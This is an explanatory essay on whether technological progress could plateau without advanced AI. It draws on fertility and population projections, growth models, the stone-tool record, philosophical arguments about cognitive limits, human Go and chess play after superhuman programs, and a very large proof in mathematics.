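*World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It estimates the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Women had 2.3 children on average in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself.

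The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, which has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) reports that the population peaks in their model at about 9 billion in 2056.

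What happens after the peak matters more for technology, and few projections go that far. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, women eventually have 1.75 children on average, and the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, or about 0.4% a year, to about 4.2 billion. Across all the scenarios, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion, so we can't be confident that it will shrink for centuries.

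Suppose researchers remain a fixed share of the world's population and the other numbers in the table stay the same. If the population follows the UN path to its peak and then falls by 0.43% a year, the whole future will contain about 360 years' worth of research at today's pace, and technology will level off at about 2.3 times its present level. If the population peaks at 9 billion in 2056 and then falls by 0.9% a year, the rate implied by a steady 1.56 children per woman, the future will contain only about 150 years' worth of research, and technology will level off at about 1.8 times its present level.

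The number of researchers could also start to fall before the world's population peaks. According to the UN, populations had already peaked before 2024 in 63 countries and areas, which hold 28% of the world's people. In many countries that do a lot of research, such as Japan, Germany and Italy, women have averaged well under two children for years.

### Hanson's innovation pause

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler method in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will grow until population peaks in about 30 years and then shrink.

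A shrinking economy produces only a finite amount in total, even over an infinite future. Hanson asks how long a growing economy of the same initial size would take to produce as much. If the growing economy doubles every D years and the shrinking one halves every H years, the answer is

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If women have 1.48 children on average, the population halves in 60 years, and the formula gives 43 years' worth of further innovation at the familiar pace after the peak. Adding the 30 years before the peak brings the total to 73 years' worth. The total is 92 with 1.68 children per woman and 58 with 1.05. After that, Hanson expects innovation to "grind to a halt" until well after fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later.

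Hanson calls this a pause because he expects fertility to rise again eventually. His estimate includes AI only as a way to avoid the pause, if people build it in time, so the estimate applies directly to a world where they never build it.

One of Hanson's readers objected that innovation had caused population growth rather than the other way round, and that with much better institutions a population a tenth of today's could innovate more than we do. In the idea-production equation, better institutions raise *a*, and a tenfold rise in *a* would make up for a tenfold fall in *N* if λ is 1. But if the population keeps falling, *a* must keep rising to compensate, and nobody has shown that institutions can improve without limit.

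### Growth that already depended on temporary gains

Growth could slow sharply even before the population falls. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, divided up the growth of American output per hour between 1950 and 2007, which averaged about 2% a year:

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Share of growth | Can it continue forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.4 | 20% | No |
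| A larger share of workers doing research in advanced countries | 1.2 | 58% | No |
| More people | 0.4 | 21% | Only if population keeps growing |

Education can't keep rising at the old rate because people would eventually spend their whole lives in school. American schooling rose quickly for people born before 1950, then much more slowly, and stopped rising for the most recent generations in the data. The share of workers doing research can't exceed 100%. Without increases in schooling and the research share, growth would fall from 2% a year to about 0.4%, and without population growth the remaining 0.4% would fade too.

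The split between research and population depends on the idea-production equation. Technology grew by 1.61% a year while the number of researchers grew by 4.2%, so Fernald and Jones infer that 1% more researchers eventually means 0.38% more technology. If some of the growth in technology had other causes, they credit too much of it to research. Their measure of the temporary gains may also be too narrow. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, a later paper by Jones, adds the gain from better use of people's talents, which is also temporary because it ends once everyone is in the right job.

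Fernald and Jones also warn that the equation might not describe the future. Discoveries could start to make later ones easier, and if that effect were strong enough, even a shrinking population might escape the limit. New general-purpose technologies could bring alternating good and bad periods. Or people could run out of ideas, in which case technology would reach a plateau however many researchers there were.

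### More researchers from poorer countries

Most people who could do research never get the chance, and many of them live in poorer countries. In 1978, China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering, but by 2010 it awarded 25% more than the United States. Fernald and Jones point out that China and India together have more than a third of the world's people and had contributed very little to the technological frontier over the previous 50 years. They expected this unused talent to let the number of researchers grow rapidly for at least several decades.

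This is a good reason to doubt that progress will stall soon, but it doesn't remove the limit. If the number of researchers jumped tenfold tomorrow and then fell by 1% a year, the limit in the example would only about double, from 1.59 to 3.14. Brink Lindsey, who writes for the think tank Niskanen Center, therefore describes both the search for "missing Einsteins" and migration to the most innovative countries as stopgaps.

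A gradual increase in the share of people doing research would also delay the decline in the number of researchers. If the population falls by 1% a year while the share rises by 1% a year, the number of researchers stays constant. A tenfold rise in the share would keep the number from falling for about 230 years.

### Whether birth rates will recover

A lasting recovery in fertility would end the plateau, even if the population stayed below its present size. Jones distinguishes a small population from a shrinking one, because in the model even a small constant population raises technology without limit. Progress could be very slow, though. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year for 200 years and then stabilised at 14% of today's, technology would take about another 6,200 years to double. The equation also leaves out the fact that very small societies can lose technology.

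There is little sign of a recovery so far. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked at how many children women have over their lifetimes and found no rebound anywhere after this number had fallen low. Policies that encourage births can raise yearly birth rates a lot without much changing the lifetime total, for example if couples have the same number of children sooner. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also expect only a small rebound unless society changes a great deal. But low fertility is recent in most countries, and a few decades of evidence can't rule out a recovery in 200 years.

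Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues argue in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* that evolution won't necessarily stop the population from shrinking. Some people expect it to, because high-fertility groups should eventually outnumber everyone else if they keep growing. Ultra-Orthodox families in Israel, for example, had more than seven children on average in recent decades. Children of large families tend to have larger families themselves, but they can still have fewer children than their parents did. If fertility falls within every group, the high-fertility groups can become a larger share of the population while the total keeps shrinking.

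Governments might also wait too long to encourage births. In Jones's model, parents have too few children because they don't consider how their children's ideas would benefit everyone else. A government could correct this, but if it delays long enough, new ideas each year become so few relative to existing knowledge that an extra researcher is worth little. Even a government that cared about every family's welfare might then accept the decline. This result depends on Jones's assumptions about how much people value having descendants, and a government whose goal was human survival would choose differently.

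### Longer working lives

People could also do research for longer. The UN recommends that ageing countries give people more opportunities to keep working if they can and want to. Lindsey imagines anti-ageing treatments extending the prime working years from 25–54 to 25–84 or even 25–114.

If this doubled the number of researchers at every future date, the limit in the example would rise from 1.59 to 1.91. Tripling it would raise the limit to 2.15. Longer working lives alone could offset a 1% yearly decline in population only if they kept doubling about every 70 years.

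Longer careers would also ease the burden of knowledge, but only if people stayed inventive for longer. The innovators Benjamin Jones studied started later but did not stay inventive to a later age. Treatments that kept the brain young might change that.

Lindsey suggests that longer lives could also raise fertility, since twenty years of raising children would take up a smaller part of a career. The population might then stop shrinking, which would help technology far more than the extra working years would.

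### Whether fewer workers could speed up invention

A shortage of workers gives companies a reason to invent machines that can do the work instead. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, found that countries with lower birth rates later had faster growth in productivity and in output per working-age adult, and more patents for labour-saving technology. One fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26% higher output per working-age adult in 2020, according to figures in NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026).

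The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that low birth rates caused the difference. The link across countries weakens and loses statistical significance in the main comparison once the economists adjust for education, urbanisation, region and other differences. Smith also quotes Fernández-Villaverde's objection that seven decades of data contain nothing like today's lowest birth rates. A population loses about 60% of its people in a century at 1.56 children per woman, and more than 96% at 0.75.

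Even if the finding is right, it is weak evidence about a world in which every country's population shrinks. A country with few births can buy machines and borrow ideas from countries with many, so its technology doesn't depend only on its own researchers, but the world as a whole has no outside source of either. Labour scarcity might still direct more research towards automation, but without advanced AI people would have to do that research, and there would be fewer of them each year.

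## Stone tools: a long plateau that may have been set by the mind

A society can stop advancing because it has too few people, even if they have the mental ability to advance further. Archaeologists have also proposed a cognitive cause for the longest known plateau. Early human relatives made similar stone tools for more than a million years, perhaps because they could not learn or pass on anything much more complicated.

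Their best-known tool is the *Acheulean handaxe*, a stone flaked on both faces around a long axis to leave a sharp edge. *The acheulean handaxe* (Corbey, Jagich and colleagues, 2016) dates the oldest to about 1.76 million years ago and the youngest to between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, a span of roughly a hundred thousand generations. Archaeologists have found several hundred thousand handaxes, from England to South Africa, India and China. Two extinct species, *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, probably made them.

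Technology did change a little in that time. Handaxes generally became smaller, thinner and more finely made, and *Homo erectus* did not follow one fixed design even early on. *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago* compares three groups of handaxes from the same part of Ethiopia and finds large differences in shape and method, with no steady progress towards a standard form. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, lists few other inventions for a period of more than a million years. They include bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago and definite use of fire by 780,000 years ago.

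### Counting the steps in a stone tool

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured progress over such a long time by comparing how complicated stone tools were to make. They wanted to know when our ancestors came to depend on *cumulative culture*, in which improvements build up over generations until nobody could invent the result alone.

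They broke each toolmaking method into steps. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022), a dissertation based on an earlier version of the data, lists 33 possible steps, such as turning the stone to find a new place to strike, or grinding an edge. Each step counts once, however often the toolmaker repeats it. According to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, a 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia took three steps to make, and a 10,000-year-old blade from Finland took 19.

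Paige and Perreault then estimated a baseline for how complex tools can get without cumulative culture. They used the tools of other primates and the results of experiments with inexperienced toolmakers and with random flaking. In the random-flaking experiments, a skilled person struck flakes from randomly chosen places on a stone, with no plan for its final shape. Some of the results looked like handaxes, and by Paige's count the most complex took five steps. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo take up to six steps to turn a plant stem into a brush-tipped probe for catching termites.

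The ranges below come from Scientific American and from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). The last range leaves out the Finnish blade.

| Toolmakers | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

For 1.2 million years, the most complicated toolmaking methods took only one more step than a chimpanzee's termite probe. Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors probably relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, because their tools became significantly more complex than the baseline only after that.

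The date depends on how much that one extra step matters. In the dissertation, Paige put the change at about 1.8 million years ago, because toolmakers at a site called Nyabusosi had used seven steps by then. But the dissertation also gives good evidence of a plateau, since nobody in its data exceeded seven steps for the next million years. Toolmakers at Boxgrove in England reached nine about 500,000 years ago.

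Counting steps also misses some kinds of difficulty. A symmetrical handaxe may take dozens of careful blows, but it scores no higher than a crude one if the maker used the same techniques. Key points out that Acheulean tools take a long time to learn to make, and that making them activates brain regions involved in language. So step counts may understate how much the minds of these toolmakers had advanced.

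### Gaps in the record

The take-off could be partly an illusion, because old sites are rare. Of the 56 toolmaking methods in Paige's dissertation, only 12 are more than 770,000 years old. That is about one for every 210,000 years of the earlier period, compared with one for every 17,500 years since. Archaeologists could easily have missed a short-lived tradition of complex toolmaking from the earlier period. When Paige repeated the analysis with only about three of the recent methods, Paige could no longer date the speed-up, which might have happened at almost any time in the past 3.4 million years.

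The median number of steps in a method also rose, from five before 800,000 years ago to ten between 770,000 and 12,000 years ago. A bigger sample tends to contain more extreme cases, but it shouldn't raise the median. If early methods had been as complex as the later ones, each would have had at most an even chance of taking fewer than ten steps. The chance that all 12 early methods did so would be less than one in 4,000, treating the sites as independent. Missing sites alone are therefore a poor explanation for the rise, although wear on older stones can also hide some of the steps.

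We know much less about tools made of anything but stone. Mesoudi, whose models of learning produce a ceiling on skill, told Scientific American that wooden structures, ropes or nets might have shown cumulative culture earlier but left no trace. The oldest known wooden spears come from waterlogged ground in northern Europe, where wood survives unusually well. Stone toolmaking could have plateaued while the same people got better at working wood.

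### What might have held the toolmakers back

The cognitive explanation is that toolmaking became as complicated as the toolmakers could learn and teach. In Mesoudi's models, skill stops growing when each generation uses all its effort to learn what the last one knew. Paige suggests that a similar limit could have kept stone tools unchanged for long periods, until a larger brain, a longer childhood or better teaching made complex methods easier to pass on.

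Fossils give this some support, because brains grew over the period. Key links the more complex tools of the last 600,000 years to changes in the size and structure of the brain and possibly to complex language, but the dates are too rough to show whether the tools or these changes came first. Key argues that tools and brains each influenced the other, since people who depended on tools had more to gain from a brain good at making them.

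The toolmakers may also have been clever enough as individuals but bad at teaching. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed what kind of teaching people would have needed to pass on each of 103 Stone Age practices. They concluded that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and words, at least 600,000 years ago. This matches Paige and Perreault's date, but the two results aren't independent, because both rely on judging how hard ancient objects were to make.

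Simple methods can last a long time even without good teaching if each generation can reinvent them. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* reports that modern people worked out early stone-flaking techniques without being shown how. Modern people have larger brains than *Homo erectus*, so *Homo erectus* might have found this harder. Untrained orangutans managed only one of the techniques, hitting the stone against a fixed surface.

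Corbey and colleagues suggest that handaxe makers partly inherited their skill genetically, much as birds inherit the ability to build nests. Long-tailed tits, for example, build a hollow ball from thousands of pieces of moss, lichen and spiderweb, with little or no learning from other birds. One of their arguments is based on copying errors. People who copy an object are typically off by 3–5%, and these errors accumulate when others copy the copies. If nothing had corrected random errors of 3%, handaxes would have differed in size by a factor of thousands after a hundred thousand generations.

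Something must have corrected the copying errors, but it need not have been genes. *An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation* points out that a handaxe has to fit in the user's hand. Toolmakers could have noticed when a handaxe was too big and made the next one smaller. Handaxes may have stayed the same because they were good enough.

That explanation accounts for the handaxe's stable shape better than for the scarcity of other new tools. The toolmakers lived through changing climates and spread into new habitats, where different tools should sometimes have been useful, but Corbey and colleagues note that handaxes did not change in response. The existing tools may still have persisted partly because they were good enough, since a better tool is worth inventing only if its benefits outweigh the effort of learning to make it.

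If Paige and Perreault are right, the handaxe makers are also a poor model for us, because they had hardly begun to accumulate knowledge across generations and so were not a cumulative culture that had reached its limit. Predictions of a ceiling for modern technology concern a society that already writes down its discoveries, teaches them and builds on them.

### Tasmania and the size of populations

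Another possibility is that early groups were too small and scattered to keep complicated skills alive. Key (2024), in *Regional extinction(s) but continental persistence in European Acheulean culture*, found that handaxe making disappeared from parts of Europe while surviving on the continent as a whole, as we might expect if small groups sometimes died out or lost the skill. Simpler toolmaking skills seem to have been lost less easily. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the pre-Acheulean African record long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools.

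Tasmania is the most famous test of this idea, because its people had modern minds. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia after the last ice age, and archaeologists have found that some tools, including bone tools, later went out of use. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to maintain its skills. In his account, as in Mesoudi's simplest model, copying usually loses some skill, and a small population produces too few lucky improvements to make up for the losses.

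If Henrich is right, technology can decline without any change in the brain, and simple tools are weak evidence of simple minds. But the Tasmanian decline is disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review that found Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things after their isolation, including canoes, clothes and stone tools. They may also have given up some tools because they no longer needed them.

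Researchers disagree about the model too. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's result largely survived more cautious assumptions, but that a related model of technological progress in the late Stone Age did not. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population mattered much less when they defined complexity differently. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes the further objection that some small populations maintain highly complex technology.

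Comparisons of living and recent societies also give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, across 40 small food-producing societies, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many types of food-getting tool a society had and 39% of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. This could partly be because better tools let a society feed more people. Corbey and colleagues cite several studies that found no such link among hunter-gatherers, whose way of life is closer to that of the handaxe makers.

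One experiment suggests that having more people to learn from can hinder improvement. Participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Over successive generations, the planes flew further only when each person had seen one earlier participant's work, and even then they improved no more than the planes of people who practised alone. The researchers suspect that the extra examples overwhelmed people's working memory. If they are right, an individual limit prevented the groups from using what they collectively knew, though the task was brief and simple, so the result is weak evidence about skills that take years to learn.

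We therefore can't tell from Tasmania what caused the Acheulean plateau. To show that the toolmakers' minds were the limit, we would need to know whether a *Homo erectus* child raised by good teachers could have learned to make the later tools, and nobody can test that.

### Problems that an evolved mind might never solve

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that humans will never be able to solve some problems. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if the ways it forms concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. Closure depends on the kind of mind. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and humans can understand things that monkeys can't. Evolution produced our minds too, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be free of such limits.

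McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We know consciousness by introspection, which reveals nothing about brain cells, and we know the brain by observation, which reveals cells but no experiences. He thinks the link between them is an ordinary part of nature but that neither method could give us the concept of it, though a different kind of mind might find the answer easy.

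The general argument is plausible, but it doesn't show which problems are closed or whether technology depends on any of them. McGinn's other examples, such as free will and the nature of the self, are also philosophical. Closed problems would stop technology only if they also prevented progress by trial and error. Doctors, for example, have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without an agreed theory of consciousness.

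The comparison with animals is also imperfect because people, unlike rats and monkeys, have written language and mathematics, which let them reason about things they can't picture, such as ten-dimensional spaces. McGinn could reply that these tools still build on concepts our minds can form. But people have already extended their concepts so far that it is hard to predict where they must stop.

### Universal explainers with limited time

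The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in The Beginning of Infinity (2011). He thinks humans crossed a threshold and became *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He compares this threshold to one in computing. Early calculating machines could each do only a few tasks, but a machine that can follow any program can do every computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. On this view, an alien might think faster or remember more than we do, but it could not have an explanation that we could never grasp.

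But a person can compute something without understanding it. With enough paper, they could carry out every step of a program by hand and have no idea what it was for. Deutsch agrees that explaining takes something extra, which he calls creativity, but he admits he doesn't know how it works. It is hard to be sure that creativity has no limits without knowing how it works.

Deutsch also has an explanation for long periods without progress. He suggests that people first used their creativity to copy their group's customs accurately, and that societies which discouraged new ideas stagnated even though their members could have understood much more. The handaxe makers might be an extreme case, if they had crossed the threshold at all. The stone tools provide no evidence of a threshold that only our species crossed. In Paige's data, Neanderthal methods took 9 to 13 steps and modern human methods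 from before 12,000 years ago took 7 to 15, with nearly the same median.

Even if Deutsch is right, people could still reach a practical ceiling. A home computer from the 1980s can in principle run any program that a supercomputer can, if someone keeps adding memory. But if it is a billion times slower, a job that takes the supercomputer an hour will take it more than 100,000 years. People have even less time, because they are limited by their lifespans. If an invention required somebody to understand an idea that takes 80 years of study, almost nobody would live long enough to finish and then use it, even though each step might be easy to follow. Writing the idea down would solve the problem of memory, but somebody would still need the time to read and understand it.

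Dividing the work would help only if no single person had to understand the whole idea. Deutsch gave a better reply in The Fabric of Reality (1997), where he argued that understanding everything people know is getting easier, because deeper theories replace long lists of separate facts. This happened in physics in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics let young physicists contribute sooner. But American inventors after 1975 started later and specialised more, so in their case better theories did not keep up with the growth of knowledge.

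Deutsch would also count slow thinking, poor memory and short lives as problems for technology to solve. People without advanced AI could still use ordinary computers and might learn to slow ageing. But if learning to slow ageing took more study than a lifetime allowed, and specialists couldn't divide the problem, being able to understand the answer in principle would not help people find it.

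## The game of Go: human play before and after superhuman programs

People may fail to advance because they can't find a better idea, or because they couldn't understand one if they were shown it. Usually we can't tell which, because nobody has the better idea. Go is an exception. Professionals have kept records of their games for centuries, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Stronger programs soon followed, and researchers can use them to score the moves people made before and after that match.

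Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. The rules are short, but more than 94 quadrillion games are possible after only seven moves (Beheim, 2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*), so neither people nor computers can check every line of play. No human has had an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, above 3,900. The program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

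### Six flat decades

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it rated best. If those chances are 49% and 52%, for example, the player gave up three percentage points. According to ZME Science, the yearly median of the resulting quality index stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 before superhuman programs arrived, then rose sharply.

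Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) measured the improvement in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Before 2017, when the first superhuman program became available to the public, professionals gave up an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards they gave up 0.756 points less, or about 30%. Professionals can't consult a program during a match, so the players themselves must have got better.

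The programs probably caused the improvement in human play. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

A competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Shin's data show only a minimal effect. The effect is small compared with the programs' remaining lead over professionals, who still gave up about 1.7 points per move, but large compared with the change in professional play over the previous six decades.

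Over a longer period, human play did improve somewhat. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a comparison of 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the program's choices increasingly often over the centuries, and then much more often from 2017.

### Copying and learning

Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues therefore also looked at novel moves, which nobody had previously played after the same sequence of moves. After 2016, players introduced novel moves earlier in their games. Scientific American reports that novel moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo's victories and better afterwards.

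This doesn't rule out copying, because a move can be new to professional play and still come from a program the player studied at home. Choi and colleagues found that players chose the move the program rated highest more often than before, and that they improved most early in the game, when they are most likely to meet a position they have prepared. The study provides little evidence about later stages, because its totals work out to exactly 30 moves per game. A professional game lasts about 216 moves, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020).

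But Choi and colleagues also found that players made fewer serious errors and that their worst mistakes were less damaging. Memorised moves can't easily explain this, because opponents soon reach positions that neither has studied. The programs could show which move was better and by how much, but players had to work out the reasons themselves. A player who could do that and apply the reasons in a new position had learned something more general than a list of moves.

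### Whether the change lasted

Shin and colleagues found that human players made better moves throughout 2018–2021. The best evidence for the years since then concerns style rather than quality. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, which is how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on others. They had a program add a stone at a random point, then checked which groups of stones and disputed areas became safer or weaker together.

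Tension in professional games was fairly level from 1980 to 2007. It rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. The measure covers the first 200 moves, so the change in style extends well beyond the opening. Higher tension doesn't mean better play, since beginners' games have even more tension than professionals' because beginners get into messy local fights.

The rise also began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone appeared around then, but professionals can't have learned much from them. Bilalić and colleagues put Crazy Stone's rating at about 2,000, compared with almost 4,000 for the best humans. Professionals may have been developing a more complicated style on their own.

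Beheim's study, which compared each year's opening moves with those of the year before, seems to show a smaller and briefer effect. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but in the most recent years it has changed no faster than before AlphaGo. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) treats this as a warning against inferring lasting change from a burst of novelty. But Beheim's measure would return to normal even if players had permanently adopted better moves, because they would have stopped switching.

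More importantly, no new families of openings appeared. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and still arrived at openings that people already used. People had found the main openings but were choosing less well among the moves that followed. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, but this was too pessimistic, at least about openings.

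### A limit on finding and a limit on understanding

If players improved once programs showed them better moves, the earlier plateau was at least partly a limit on finding ideas rather than understanding them. The most famous such move is the 37th of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* classes the move as knowledge unique to machines. But people may easily learn some of that knowledge once they see it, just as mathematicians may be able to follow a proof they could not find.

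We can be fairly confident that the 30% of the gap that players closed came from ideas they were able to use but had not found on their own. The other 70% is harder to explain. The programs may rely on ideas that people can't grasp, or people may understand the ideas but be unable to calculate far enough ahead during a game. Cerioli and colleagues found that human errors increase through the late middle of the game, as unsettled fights accumulate, while programs' error rates stay low. They suspect that limited working memory leads people to settle fights early, but they did not test players' memories.

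Without advanced AI, nobody would have shown professionals the better moves, and they might have stayed on their plateau for decades more. A limit on finding ideas is therefore serious, but it is less permanent than a limit on understanding them, because someone may eventually have the idea. In the early 1930s, for example, young Japanese professionals transformed the opening without help from machines.

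It is also unclear whether a cognitive limit kept players from finding better moves. The quality of moves hardly changed between 1946–1972 and 1992–2015, even though the number of players in Beheim's database rose from 881 to 3,334. Progress resumed after superhuman programs arrived, as we would expect if human cognition had been the limit. But AlphaGo Zero also had far more practice than any human. It played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days. A person playing five games a day would need almost 16,000 years to play that many. People might have found many of the same moves with that much experience.

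Professionals may also have explored too little. The variety of their first two moves peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and reached its lowest point in 2012. Beheim links the decline to players merging from many small groups into a few large ones, which can settle on the same ideas too quickly. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a popular move with a respectable record of wins, and professionals soon stopped playing it. Professionals also had little reason to take risks, since they only had to beat one another.

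### Chess players improved before computers could teach them

Chess players improved over the twentieth century. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, used one chess program to score more than 24,000 games from the previous 125 years. According to Cosmos' *Technology helps make better chess players*, the share of moves that matched the program's choice rose from 44% at the start of that period to 52% by the 1990s and 60% by 2010.

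Most of the first increase can't have come from studying with superhuman programs. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the programs available to players did not match the best humans until the early to mid-2000s. So people can keep getting better at a difficult game for a century by learning from one another.

Ratings show a similar pattern, if the same rating means the same strength in every period. Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011) compared ratings with the quality of players' moves and found little or no inflation. Marginal Revolution's *Are chess players getting better over time?* (2011) quotes their observation that only two players had ratings above 2,700 in the 1970s, compared with thirty or more in a typical year of the 2000s. Some of that increase could be due to more people playing chess, and by the 2000s players could also learn from strong programs.

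The later record of chess is better evidence for a cognitive ceiling than anything in Go. Bilalić and colleagues measured the quality of moves by each year's top 20 players from 1985 to 2021. It was level until the mid-1990s, improved until the early 2010s and then levelled off, even though programs were by then far better than any human and still improving. In the late 2010s, new programs based on neural networks brought a different style of play but no visible gain in quality. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called one of them, AlphaZero, his "hero", but his own most accurate play had come earlier, in 2012–2013.

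These players could look up better moves whenever they liked, so finding them was no longer the main obstacle. They may have reached the limit of what a person can remember and calculate during a game. But some players already scored 97% for accuracy over a year, which left little room for improvement on that measure, and the new programs were only slightly stronger than the ones players already had. Faster games and online tournaments may explain why quality fell in 2020 and 2021.

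### Why technology is not a board game

Players study together between matches, but during a match each player has to keep track of the whole position and choose every move alone, without notes, a computer or colleagues. Engineers can use all three. The plateaus in Go and chess are therefore better evidence about individual minds than about collective capacity, which is what limits technology.

New tools also change the problems that inventors face. A better microscope gives biologists facts that nobody had before, and some problems that had been too hard become easy. Go players in 2026 have the same board and stones as players in 1950, so they can improve only by thinking better about the same positions. Rule changes can alter the problems Go players face, but this happens far less often and less radically than in technology. In the early 1950s it became standard to give White extra points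 for moving second, so White no longer had to play so aggressively to catch up, and Black could no longer play so defensively.

Go also has a best possible result from every position, so human play would eventually stop improving even if players had unlimited ability. Technology may have no such limit, or one too distant to matter.

New technologies may be harder to evaluate than Go moves, though. A program can evaluate a move within seconds, whereas finding out whether a new drug works can take years and a lot of money. Regan and Haworth's method applies to other kinds of decision only if each option has a well-defined value. Nobody can score the technologies of 1950 against the best that people could have built at the time, so a society could miss good inventions for decades, as Go players missed good moves, and have no way to find out.

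## Mathematics: old problems that AI solved in 2026

Mathematicians can write everything down, divide the work and use computers, which Go players can't do during a match. A ceiling in mathematics would therefore be better evidence of a limit on what people can achieve together. Any such ceiling would have to be high, because mathematicians have already completed a proof that is too large for almost any one of them to handle alone.

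That theorem is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is roughly a complete set of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups don't break down into smaller ones, much as prime numbers don't factor. The theorem lists every finite simple group: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in some 500 articles totaling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete, but the proof of one case had a gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

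Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a second, shorter proof while people who understood the first one were still around. Gorenstein died before the first volume appeared in 1994. By 2023 Lyons, Solomon and their later co-authors had published ten volumes but had not finished the proof. Many of the original experts had retired or died, and few young mathematicians had replaced them, because the field's main problem was already solved.

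So experts became scarce because newcomers had little reason to join them, even though people were capable of learning the subject. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, could help even if advanced AI were never built. If people wrote the whole classification in Lean, a computer could confirm the theorem long after the last expert had died. But somebody would still have to learn the ideas to build on them.

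Economists have also looked for the burden of knowledge in mathematics. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had led some subfields, and much of their work reached the West suddenly around 1990. Western mathematicians in those subfields therefore had more to learn, and their teams grew faster than teams in subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been weak. E-mail and cheap travel can't easily explain the difference, since they helped both groups. Jan Brendel and Sascha Schweitzer later found signs of the burden in mathematicians' careers.

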